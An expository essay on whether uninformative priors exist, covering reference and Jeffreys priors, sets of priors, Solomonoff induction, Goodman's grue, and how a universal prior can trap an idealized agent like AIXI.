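In *Reference Posterior Distributions for Bayesian Inference* (1979), the Spanish statistician José Bernardo looked for posteriors that approximately describe what the data imply without bringing in any other information. To get them, he proposed choosing the prior that the data can be expected to change the most.

The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the posterior equals the prior and grows as they move apart. Nobody knows the data in advance, so the divergence has to be averaged over the results that the model and the prior together predict:

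$$I(\theta;X) = \int p(x)\int p(\theta\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta\,dx.$$

This is the mutual information between the unknown and the data. It measures how much someone who starts from the prior $p(\theta)$ should expect to learn from the experiment.

A single toss of a coin can convey at most one bit about the coin's bias. On average, it conveys 0.28 bits under Laplace's uniform prior and 0.44 under the Jeffreys prior. The prior that reaches the maximum of one bit puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. This is a ridiculous belief about real coins, and after one head it makes a second head certain.

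Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment without limit, and defined the reference prior as the one that the maximization approaches. For one continuous unknown, under fairly mild conditions, this is the Jeffreys prior. Two quite different arguments thus lead to the same formula, which is some evidence that the formula is not arbitrary. Van Biesbroeck (2023), in *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence*, adds to that evidence by showing that, without further constraints, the Jeffreys prior is still the maximizing prior when a broader family of measures replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

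For a finite list of hypotheses that the data can distinguish, the reference prior gives each hypothesis equal weight. The prior therefore depends on which hypotheses someone chose to list.

*The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) defines the method rigorously. Many reference priors are improper, meaning that their total weight is infinite, and the definition allows them only under certain conditions. One is that the posterior must have a finite total weight for every possible set of data. Haldane's prior fails this test because its posterior after ten straight successes has infinite total weight.

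The formal rules do not determine a prior when the data are ambiguous, as they were for $f_1$ and $f_2$. In a version with ordinary numbers, suppose the unknown function is $x + c\,(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ plus some noise, and the learner only ever sees the inputs 4, 8 and 11. Since $c$ has no effect on those data, the Fisher information about it is zero everywhere and the Jeffreys formula gives no prior. Maximizing mutual information does not single one out either, because the mutual information is zero whatever prior the learner puts on $c$. The rules measure neutrality by what an experiment can reveal, and this experiment reveals nothing about $c$.

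### Which unknown matters?

Jeffreys was unhappy with his own rule when there was more than one unknown. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996), a survey of the field, explains why. For a bell curve with unknown center and unknown width $\sigma$, the general rule gives a prior proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. The rule can also be applied to several groups of measurements that share a width but have different centers. For a given group average and pooled spread from 30 measurements, the uncertainty about any one center is then the same whether there is one center to estimate or ten. Jeffreys thought this unacceptable and recommended treating the centers separately from the width, which gives a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$.

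Jeffreys's unmodified rule can give badly wrong estimates when the number of unknowns grows with the data. Suppose a laboratory measures each of $n$ objects twice with the same instrument to estimate the variance of the instrument's error. Each object's true value is also unknown, so every new object adds another unknown. The rule gives a prior proportional to $1/\sigma^{n+1}$. As $n$ grows, the resulting estimate of the variance converges to half the true value, so measuring more objects this way doesn't correct it.

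Bernardo and James Berger dealt with such cases by asking which unknown the investigator cares about. They first find the reference prior for the other unknowns (the nuisance parameters), holding the one of interest fixed. Then they average the nuisance parameters out of the model and find the reference prior for the unknown that remains. For the laboratory, this gives $1/\sigma$, and the estimate converges on the right answer.

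As a result, one model no longer has a single neutral prior. Someone interested in the instrument's error and someone interested in the first object may need different priors for the same measurements. With more than two groups of unknowns, the investigator has to rank them by importance, and Kass and Wasserman report that different rankings generally give different priors. *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters* (Clarke and Wasserman, 1993) studies the conflict between being noninformative about one parameter and being noninformative about all of them. It looks for a compromise by maximizing the information about the parameter of interest minus a penalty, which adds another choice.

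The prior can also depend on how the statistician imagines repeating the experiment. Kass and Wasserman discuss time series in which each value is $\rho$ times the previous one plus noise. If the statistician imagines many separate series of the same length, the prior depends on that length. If the statistician imagines a single series that grows forever, the prior is smooth when $\rho$ must lie between −1 and 1, but a wider allowed range puts all the weight on its two ends.

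### Many poorly determined parameters

Kass and Wasserman concluded that Jeffreys's rules and their variants are reasonable when data are plentiful, but that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small compared with the number of parameters. Two papers by physicists have since shown how serious that danger can be.

Scientific models often have a few combinations of parameters that strongly affect the results and many more that hardly affect them. Mattingly and colleagues picture such a model as a long, thin ribbon. Distance along the ribbon measures how many distinguishable predictions lie between two points, and most of the ribbon's dimensions are too thin for the experiment to detect. The Jeffreys prior weights the ribbon by volume, so the weight it gives each part of the detectable length depends on thickness the experiment can't detect.

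A cone is the simplest example. One parameter runs along its length and 25 others run across it, and the cone is everywhere too thin for the experiment to detect its thickness. The volume near a point on the length grows as the 25th power of the distance from the tip. A prior proportional to volume therefore puts half its weight in the last 2.6% of the length and only one part in 67 million in the half nearest the tip. This prior is not neutral about the experiment's possible results, because the extra weight at the wide end comes from thickness the experiment can't detect.

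In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) tested the Jeffreys prior on a model of radioactive decay, in which the signal is the average of several decaying exponentials with unknown rates. They kept the same 26 noisy observations and varied the number of rates. With 3 rates, the prior led to a reasonable fit. With 26, it pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit to the data, and the experiment conveyed less than one bit about the rates, averaged over the results that the prior predicts. A bell-shaped prior on the logarithms of the rates did better, though Abbott and Machta acknowledge that it is not strongly principled.

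More data would fix this in principle, but Abbott and Machta note that some directions in real models commonly matter $10^{10}$ times less than the most important one, and that an experimenter would need about $10^{20}$ repetitions to make up for that. The problem comes from assuming endless repetition, which is also what makes reference priors smooth and convenient.

Both papers recommend maximizing the mutual information for the amount of data the experiment will actually produce. The resulting prior is almost always a set of separate points. For one toss, these are the two extreme coins. As the number of planned tosses rises, more points appear between them and the prior gradually approaches the Jeffreys prior. In a model with two decay rates, Mattingly and colleagues find that when the data are very noisy, the prior puts all its weight on two corners, where both rates are zero or both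 are infinite. With better data, points appear along the edge where the two rates are equal, so the model effectively has a single rate. The points spread into the interior only when the data are much better. The prior therefore favors simple models, although nobody built in a preference for simplicity. In Abbott and Machta's decay model, the prior lost nothing as the number of rates rose to 26.

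This is an impressive repair, but it makes the prior also depend on how much data will be collected, so someone who plans a hundred measurements needs a different prior from someone who plans a thousand. The prior also gives almost every possible parameter value a weight of exactly zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Mattingly and colleagues do not consider this a flaw, because the gaps between the values with nonzero weight are too small for the planned experiment to detect. That seems fair for a planned experiment, but the prior would be a poor starting point for a learner that keeps receiving data indefinitely.

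The 26-rate failure counts against Jeffreys's general rule more than against Berger and Bernardo's method, which they designed to avoid treating all parameters at once. But their method requires ranking the parameters, and there is no obvious way to rank 26 interchangeable rates.

### Reference priors for neural networks

In a neural network, the data leave far more parameters poorly determined than in any of these models. *Deep Reference Priors* (Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari, 2022) nevertheless computes an approximate reference prior for networks that classify images. Because the best prior for finite data puts all its probability on a discrete set of points, the paper represents it by a handful of complete networks and adjusts all their weights together.

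For classification, the mutual information is the uncertainty of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. Maximizing it requires images but no labels, and produces networks that are each confident but disagree with one another. The labeled images then favor the networks that classify them correctly, although in practice the method does both steps at once.

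The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The method reached 85.5% accuracy with 50 labeled images and the rest unlabeled, and 93.5% with 1,000 labeled images. One version of FixMatch, a standard method for learning from partly labeled data, reached 86.2% with 40 labeled images, and the newer FlexMatch reached 95.0%. Both had trained five times as long. The method also did well at transferring what a network had learned from one task to another. In one test, a network trained on one group of vehicles had to learn to classify a different group. The method reached 86%, compared with 66% for ordinary fine-tuning, which cannot use the unlabeled images.

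These results are useful, but they are weak evidence about neutrality, because the method departs from the definition in several places. It uses only four networks. It calculates the information as if there were two data points, which according to the paper is a deliberate restriction on the class of models. One of the two uncertainty terms has an adjustable weight that should be 1, but the experiments set it to 0.1. The method also relies on altered copies of each image, such as mirror images, which builds in the knowledge that a reflected dog is still a dog. Finally, it uses a technique from existing methods to keep the more reliable predictions from shifting during training. Without that technique, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten categories.

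Later work has mostly addressed smaller problems. Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025), in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, cite the image experiments but use a network to generate samples from the reference prior of a conventional statistical model. They note that this already takes a lot of computation, and takes more as the number of unknowns grows. When the reference prior would have infinite total weight, they add a constraint to make it finite, and the shape of the resulting prior depends on which constraint the user picks. Ordinary training starts from random network weights, which have their own bias, rather than from a reference prior.

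### Using a whole set of priors

If no single prior represents ignorance, perhaps a learner should use a set of priors. The statistician Peter Walley developed this idea in the 1990s. The learner updates each prior by Bayes' rule and reports the range of answers.

For successes and failures, Walley's version can be written as a small change to Carnap's formula. Each prior in the set predicts the next success with probability

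$$\frac{r+s\,t}{n+s},$$

where $s$ is a fixed number and $t$ takes every value between 0 and 1. Before any data, the answers cover the whole range from 0 to 1, which is a much better description of knowing nothing than a confident 1/2. After ten successes in ten trials, they run from $10/(10+s)$ up to 1. With $s=1$ the interval is 91% to 100%, and with $s=2$ it is 83% to 100%. The Jeffreys answer is the midpoint of the first interval and Laplace's is the midpoint of the second.

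But someone has to choose $s$, which sets how fast the interval shrinks. With $s=100$, the interval still runs from 9% to 100% after ten straight successes.

A learner that avoids that choice by putting every possible prior in the set never learns. One prior in the set has nearly all its weight packed tightly around a success rate of 1%, and another has it packed around 99%. Ten successes hardly move either of them. More data would eventually move those two, but for any amount of data the set contains others packed so tightly that they hardly move, so the range of answers stays at 0 to 1. To learn anything, the learner has to rule out some priors in advance, which is already an assumption about the world.

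A set of priors accurately represents ambiguity in the data. If the share of $f_1$ against $f_2$ ranges from 10% to 90% across the set, that range stays the same after any number of observations at 4, 8 and 11, so a reader can see that the data have not distinguished the two functions. But a system that has to output a single number for $f(0)$ still needs some way to pick one.

### Conventions or beliefs

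Most defenders of formal rules, who usually call themselves objective Bayesians, do not claim to have found the one correct description of ignorance. Kass and Wasserman show that Jeffreys himself moved away from this claim. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. By the 1950s he was comparing priors to units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when the statistician Leonard Savage objected that nobody had managed to define "know nothing".

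Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, takes a similar position, calling the long search for a unique noninformative prior misguided and offering reference priors as standards for scientific communication. He accepts that they depend on the experimental design and the quantity of interest, because they describe what a particular experiment can show about a particular question. A scientist with strong opinions can compare their posterior with the reference posterior to see how much those opinions contributed. He borrows the analogy of a jury, whose members should have no connection with the case so that the testimony outweighs their earlier opinions.

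The best argument for using the Jeffreys prior as a convention is how well its intervals perform under repeated use. A 95% posterior interval should contain the truth about 95% of the time. For one-sided intervals and a single unknown, the gap between the stated and actual rates normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of observations $n$ grows. With the Jeffreys prior it shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$.

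Berger and colleagues discuss an example, due to Fraser, Monette and Ng, in which a flat prior fails this test badly. The unknown is a positive whole number $\theta$, and the experiment returns, with equal probability, half of $\theta$ (rounded down), twice $\theta$, or twice $\theta$ plus one. If the result is 10, then $\theta$ must be 5, 20 or 21. A flat prior gives each a probability of 1/3, so "20 or 21" gets 2/3. But a bet on the two larger candidates wins only when the experiment halves $\theta$, which happens one time in three whatever $\theta$ is. A prior proportional to $1/\theta$ gives "20 or 21" a probability of about 1/3. In this example, one formal prior is better than another in a clear sense that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

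Subjective Bayesians, following Savage and Bruno de Finetti, treat a prior as a statement of what a particular person believes. They see no need for a special way to express ignorance, and they don't think unequal weights need more justification than equal ones. On this view, a prior that changes with the stopping plan cannot be a belief about the coin.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld presses a related objection against maximum entropy, which Kass and Wasserman summarize. Someone knows that a die's rolls average 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. Then they learn that a roll came up odd. Bayes' rule gives one, three and five a probability of 1/3 each, but maximizing entropy again with "odd" as a second constraint gives them about 22%, 32% and 47%. A defender can reply that the average of 3.5 described the die before the roll and should not constrain beliefs about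 this roll afterwards. That reply works for the die, but it requires somebody to decide which information counts as a constraint and which as data, and maximum entropy doesn't determine which is which.

Calling priors conventions answers part of this. A convention, like the meter, need not express a belief, and a journal could sensibly require authors to report a reference posterior alongside their own. But adopting a convention doesn't settle what a person should expect. Irony and Singpurwalla (1997) asked Bernardo whether people who use such priors are really honest Bayesians. He would not call them dishonest, but thought they were too often "not precisely aware of the implications of their use".

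The subjectivists have the more consistent theory, but they have trouble applying it. Kass and Wasserman observed that most Bayesian analyses used priors from formal rules even though most Bayesians professed subjectivism, and that methods for eliciting priors from experts had little effect on statistical practice. Bernardo's explanation is that realistic models have many parameters with no simple interpretation, and it is very hard to hold a considered opinion about each of them. These are also the models in which the Jeffreys prior performs worst.

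## Does the simplest hypothesis depend on the language it is written in?

Every rule so far needs someone to supply a list of hypotheses or a statistical model. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer program can produce and gives more weight to the patterns that short programs produce. It turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, into a formula by measuring simplicity as the length of a program in bits.

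### The shortest program

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe a number consisting of one thousand 9s with a one-line program that prints a 9 a thousand times. The program has 32 characters, or 256 bits at eight bits per character. For a thousand digits drawn at random, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains all the digits, which take about 3,300 bits.

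To make this exact, we need a reference machine $U$. It has to be universal, which means that it can imitate any other computer once it has a description of that computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. Few strings are simple by this measure, because there are few short programs. On any machine, fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length have a program at least ten bits shorter than the string, but which strings these are depends on the machine.

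### Why random bits favor short programs

Now suppose that someone feeds the machine coin flips in place of a program, one bit at a time. The chance that the first flips spell out one particular program of length $\ell$ is $\tfrac12$ multiplied by itself $\ell$ times, or $2^{-\ell}$. A particular 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand tries and a 20-bit program about once in a million. The Solomonoff prior of a string is the probability that the machine's output begins with it:

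$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

The sum covers every program that makes the output begin with $x$, except those that add unnecessary bits to a shorter one. To get the probability that the next bit is 1, a learner takes the weight of $x$ followed by a 1 and divides it by the weight of $x$. No computer can calculate these weights exactly, a problem the next section comes back to.

We can get the same weights by counting. If a three-bit program prints $x$, then in a ten-bit input that starts with it, the remaining seven bits make no difference. Of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, 128 start with that program, which is one in eight, or $2^{-3}$. So the preference for short programs comes from applying the principle of indifference to inputs instead of hypotheses. But Sterkenburg points out that the fair coin is not essential. Flips of a biased coin generate the same family of priors,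 and then a program's weight no longer depends only on its length.

The Solomonoff prior avoids some problems of earlier candidates. Suppose there are a million ravens and the first thousand are all black. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that all million are black is only 0.1%, because his prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly 100%. That rate has a very short description, so the Solomonoff prior gives it some weight from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the prior is approximately independent of how a learner expresses the unknown quantity. In the cube factory, for example, a program that outputs the side length of a cube needs only a short addition to output the volume.

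### The translator

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Let $V$ be a second universal machine. Since $U$ is universal, someone can write a translator for it, which is a program that reads any program for $V$ and does what $V$ would do. Placing the translator in front of the shortest $V$-program for $x$ makes a $U$-program for $x$, so

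$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with the machines swapped. Neither translator depends on $x$. If both are at most 1,000 bits long, the two machines agree to within 1,000 bits about the complexity of every string there is.

A difference of 1,000 bits is negligible for a string whose complexity is a billion bits, but it changes the string's prior weight by a factor of $2^{1000}$, a number with 302 digits.

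This may be why descriptions of the field seem contradictory. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because the theorems they prove hold for every universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that the existing literature describes the method as highly dependent on that choice. Both descriptions are fair, because the effect of the choice depends on what we fix first. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per bit approaches zero, but if we fix a string and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything".

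### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same problem in 1955 without referring to computers. He picked a future time $t$ and called an emerald *grue* if it is examined before $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. No emerald has to change color to be grue. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after $t$.

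Green seems obviously simpler than grue, and it is in a toy language where "green" and "blue" are basic words that take 3 bits each and a clause meaning "if before time $t$, otherwise" takes 10. Grue has to be written as "green if before time $t$, otherwise blue," which takes 3 + 10 + 3 = 16 bits. With weights of $2^{-3}$ for green and $2^{-16}$ for grue, the prior odds are $2^{13}$, or 8,192 to 1, in favor of green.

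A second language has the basic words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if someone examines them before $t$ and green otherwise. In this language, "grue" takes 3 bits. A speaker has to express "green" as "grue if before time $t$, otherwise bleen", which takes 16 bits.

| Hypothesis | Basic words "green" and "blue" | Basic words "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 3 bits | 16 bits |
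| All emeralds are grue | 16 bits | 3 bits |
| Prior odds | 8,192 to 1 for green | 8,192 to 1 for grue |

Observations before $t$ don't change the odds, as with $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the first section, because every emerald examined by then would look green under either hypothesis. After $t$, the odds would change quickly. Even if an observer mistakes one color for the other 1% of the time, each emerald that looks green after $t$ favors green by 99 to 1, so two of them outweigh odds of 8,192 to 1 against green. The bias is therefore small compared with relevant evidence, but it completely determines what each speaker expects at $t$.

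Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Someone who starts with "green" and "blue" has to mention a time to define "grue", and might naturally object to "grue" for that reason. But *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that we can just as well start with "grue" and "bleen", and then we have to mention a time to define "green".

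Norton makes a better objection in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*. He argues that the riddle needs a perfect symmetry between the two pairs of words, which exists only in contrived circumstances. Green things reflect certain wavelengths of light, so a thorough grue-speaker would also need new words for wavelengths and for the instruments that measure them. This makes the second language much harder to take seriously as a description of the whole world. But many learning problems are small and self-contained, like the toy example, and in those the symmetry is easy to arrange.

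### Ten zeros, then what?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) restates the riddle using computer programs. A learner has seen ten zeros and has to predict the next bit. In Python, a two-line program prints zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter, and Neth's version takes six lines. So a learner that measures simplicity by the length of Python programs would expect another zero. But which program is shorter depends on which operations are basic in the language, and on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the program that switches to ones is shorter.

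Such a machine is easy to build. It reads the first bit of its input. If that bit is 1, the machine prints ten zeros followed by ones forever. If it is 0, the machine passes the remaining bits to an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every ordinary program with a 0 added to the front.

Suppose the ordinary machine gives a weight of 1/8 to outputs that begin with ten zeros. On the new machine, the special program contributes 1/2 and the ordinary programs together contribute half of 1/8, or 1/16. After ten zeros, the probability that the next bit is a one is therefore at least 8/9.

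The same trick works for any string. If the special program prints a particular string of a million random bits, that string has a complexity of 1 on the new machine and about a million on the ordinary one. This is consistent with the invariance theorem because the translator that lets the ordinary machine run the new machine's programs has to contain the million bits, so the theorem's constant is about a million.

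Rathmanner and Hutter call such cases a philosophical nuisance, because they only come up for machines that someone deliberately designed to be pathological. That seems right for the million random bits, since nobody could build that machine without already knowing the string. The reply is weaker for the ten zeros, because a change of only a few lines of code to the ordinary machine reverses the prediction, and the translators in both directions are therefore short.

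Muhlstein (2020) proves a general version in *The Relativity of Induction*. For any finite amount of data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, we can choose a universal language that puts those hypotheses in any order of length we like.

Choosing the simplest language does not help either, because every language is the simplest by its own measure. A language needs no translator to run its own programs, but it needs one to run programs written in any other language. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, describes this as a regress, because the instruction to "choose the simplest measure of simplicity" already requires a measure of simplicity. A case for a particular language therefore has to rest on something other than simplicity.

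### Every prior is a code

The problem is not specific to computer programs. A code assigns each hypothesis its own string of bits, called a code word. If no code word is the beginning of another, a reader can always tell where one ends. A mathematical result known as the Kraft inequality states that such a code exists for a given set of lengths $L(h)$ exactly when

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1.$$

Any such code yields a prior, with weights proportional to $2^{-L(h)}$. It also works in reverse. Starting from any prior $P$, we can give each hypothesis a code word of length

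$$L(h) = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{1}{P(h)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Probable hypotheses get short code words, so whatever the prior favors is "simple" in the matching code.

In the example of functions on nineteen numbers, the matching code for the learner that favored straight lines gives the line $f_1$ a 10-bit code word and the cubic $f_2$ an 82-bit one. For the learner that preferred the rigged-looking cubics, these lengths are swapped. Both learners prefer the simplest function that fits the data, as measured by their own codes. The learner with equal weights also has a code, but it gives every function 81 bits, so none is simpler than any other.

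Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" looks like a catch-all term for any preference a learner might have. So advice to prefer simple hypotheses has no content until someone specifies the language for measuring simplicity. Restricting the choice to Solomonoff priors adds little when the data sequence is short because, as they note, these priors can distribute their weight arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length.

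Whatever code is used, at most 100 hypotheses can have a prior of 1% or more. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, nearly all of them must therefore have tiny priors and long code words. So any prior over them must favor some hypotheses over others, but this does not determine which ones it should favor.

### Agents that never find out

An agent that chooses its own actions may never see what happens after $t$, whereas a learner that only predicts eventually will. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study this problem for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter proposed earlier. AIXI uses a Solomonoff-style prior over all the environments a computer could simulate, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. They show that nothing can hold for AIXI similar to the result for prediction, where using a different machine changes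 the bound on the number of errors only by a constant.

Their first example, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps and has two possible actions at each step. The machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine sends the environment the action the agent didn't choose. Since the key consists of coin flips, the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Under this prior, all behavior has the same expected reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to the other.

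The *dogmatic prior* is more worrying. Leike and Hutter construct it around any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever, which they call hell, once the agent departs from it. The prior favors this environment over the ordinary mixture of environments by, say, 100 to 1.

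While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything it observes, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. It therefore expects that departing from the policy at any point would earn less than 1% of the maximum reward. As long as the policy seems likely to earn more than that, the agent never departs from it, which is the only test that could prove the agent wrong. If the task is to guess bits and the policy gets only one in three right, AIXI does too, which is worse than guessing at random.

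The machine behind this prior does not have to be very strange. With odds of 100 to 1, it can run any program for the ordinary machine using 7 extra bits. For the ordinary machine to run this machine's programs, the translator has to include a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter still think such machines should count as unnatural, but they have no definition of "natural" that would exclude them.

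These priors also affect attempts to measure intelligence. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed scoring an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same machine as AIXI does. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and under some machines an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

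The underlying problem is that the agent explores too little, as do most Bayesian agents of this kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a partial remedy. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. If the odds were 100 to 1 in favor of the threat of hell, it would ignore the threat about once in a hundred draws. But sometimes a threat is real, and Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to escape any bad prior has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

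### How far the usual measures agree

Nobody uses the rigged machines in practice, and the measures people do use often agree. A thousand 9s are simpler than a thousand random digits in every ordinary programming language and for every common file compressor. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a measure that counts two objects as similar if knowing one shortens the description of the other. Using a practical compressor in place of Kolmogorov complexity, researchers have applied this measure to recover the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA alone, and a family tree of more than 50 languages. Sterkenburg cites research on neural networks by Mingard and colleagues, who used one compression-based measure of complexity and reported that others give similar results.

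This is good evidence that the usual measures pick up real structure in real data. A compressor that reproduced the biologists' tree would be surprising if simplicity were just a matter of taste. The invariance theorem also explains why large differences in length hold across languages. Suppose the translators between a set of languages are all under 1,000 bits. If one hypothesis is 5,000 bits longer than another in one of these languages, it is at least 3,000 bits longer in all the others.

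But the agreement is not independent, because people designed all these languages and compressors and made the things they often needed, such as counting, copying and repeating, short to express. People also judge a compressor by how well it works on the kinds of data they already have, so we cannot infer from its success which language suits a new kind of problem. Sterkenburg finds it interesting when a network's bias matches a popular compression method, but objects to treating that method as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity.

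The usual measures also sometimes disagree. A short program can print a million digits of $\pi$, but an ordinary file compressor shrinks them only about as much as random digits. Goertzel lists several other measures, including a program's running time and combinations of running time and length. These can rank a short, slow program as more complex than a long, fast one.

Languages that agree about large differences in simplicity may still disagree about small ones. In the toy languages, the descriptions of green and grue differ in length by only 13 bits, and a translator between two ordinary programming languages is far longer than that.

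## Can the choice of language be made harmless, or be justified?

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior accept that it depends on a reference machine. Some argue that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data. Others argue that one machine or language is better than the rest because it is natural in itself, fits what the learner already has, or matches the world.

### What a bad prior can cost

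The first reply starts from a short proof. Suppose a learner combines a list of predictors $\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$ with prior weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$, so that it gives a sequence of data $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

We can score the learner by its log loss, which for each outcome is $-\log_2$ of the probability the learner gave that outcome just before it happened. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, ten bits for 1/1,024, and zero for certainty in the right answer. The probabilities of successive outcomes multiply to give $\xi(x)$, so the losses add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x)$.

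No term in the sum is negative, so $\xi(x)$ is at least as large as any single term $w_i\,\nu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu_i(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of any predictor on its list by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits. This excess is called regret. As Sterkenburg points out, the bound holds for every sequence, so it needs no assumption about where the data come from.

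If a 1,000-bit translator connects two reference machines, using the wrong one adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total prediction loss. Over a billion predictions, that is a millionth of a bit each. The number of mistakes is also limited. If the data follow some rule exactly and the learner gave that rule a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, it can give the right answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, because each time adds at least one bit to its loss and the total can't exceed 1,000 bits. A daily weather forecaster who made all these mistakes at the start would finish making them in under three years.

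But the bound limits only the total loss, and the loss can come at any time. Take a learner that considers only green and grue, with prior odds of 8,192 to 1 for green, and suppose that emeralds are grue. Its prior on grue is 1/8,193, so its regret can't exceed about 13 bits. It loses nothing on emeralds examined before $t$, because both hypotheses predict them perfectly. The first emerald examined after $t$ is blue, and the learner loses all 13 bits on it, however many emeralds it has already seen.

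The rigged machine from the previous section, with its one-bit program for ten zeros followed by ones, shows how little a low total guarantees. Suppose the data are really zeros forever. The ordinary machine gives ten zeros a probability of 1/8, and suppose for simplicity that it is then sure of another zero. The losses in bits are:

| | First ten zeros | Eleventh zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
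| Ordinary machine | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Rigged machine | 0.83 | 3.17 | 4.00 |

The rigged machine needs only one bit more overall than the ordinary machine. It does better on the first ten bits, but then gives the eleventh a probability of only 1/9. If the first ten bits are the training data and the eleventh is the first new input, the learner looks excellent in training and then makes a confident mistake.

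The proof also assumes that the learner sees every outcome and updates on it. If the emerald learner stops updating before $t$, it loses 13 bits on every blue emerald, and no bound applies to its total loss.

### Agreement in the long run

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two learners who start from different priors and see the same data. If the second learner's prior gives positive probability to every event that the first's does, then the first learner gives probability 1 to the two coming to agree, in the sense that the largest difference between their posteriors, over all events, shrinks to zero. Neth explains that any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition in both directions, because each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

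This does have some force against rigged machines. A machine can have a short program that switches to ones after ten zeros, but it can't have a short program for every possible number of zeros, because the prior weights add up to at most one. Ebtekar and colleagues note that on any reference machine, the probability of a one after $n$ zeros goes to zero as $n$ grows.

But the theorem doesn't bound how long agreement takes, so it gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after any particular number of emeralds. It also allows exceptions. Sterkenburg reports that for every pair of Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

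A bigger limitation for ambiguous training data is that the theorem covers only events in the sequence the learners observe. Two learners who only ever see the unknown function at 4, 8 and 11 can therefore disagree about $f(0)$ forever.

The argument about switching times doesn't help much here either, because the end of training is not an arbitrary moment like the ten-thousandth zero. New inputs may differ from training inputs in some obvious way, and a short program can refer to that difference instead of storing a date.

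### Putnam's sequence

So far we have assumed that the learner can use the Solomonoff prior, which no computer can calculate. In a 1963 critique of Carnap's inductive logic, the philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a universal method to eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate, and he also wanted a computer to be able to carry it out. He showed that no method can meet both requirements.

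No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence whose next bit is 1 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

The sequences that defeat familiar methods are simple. Laplace's rule of succession starts by assigning probability 1/2 to a 1, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The construction continues 010101 forever, which is an obvious pattern. The uniform prior over sequences always assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, so the sequence that defeats it is all zeros.

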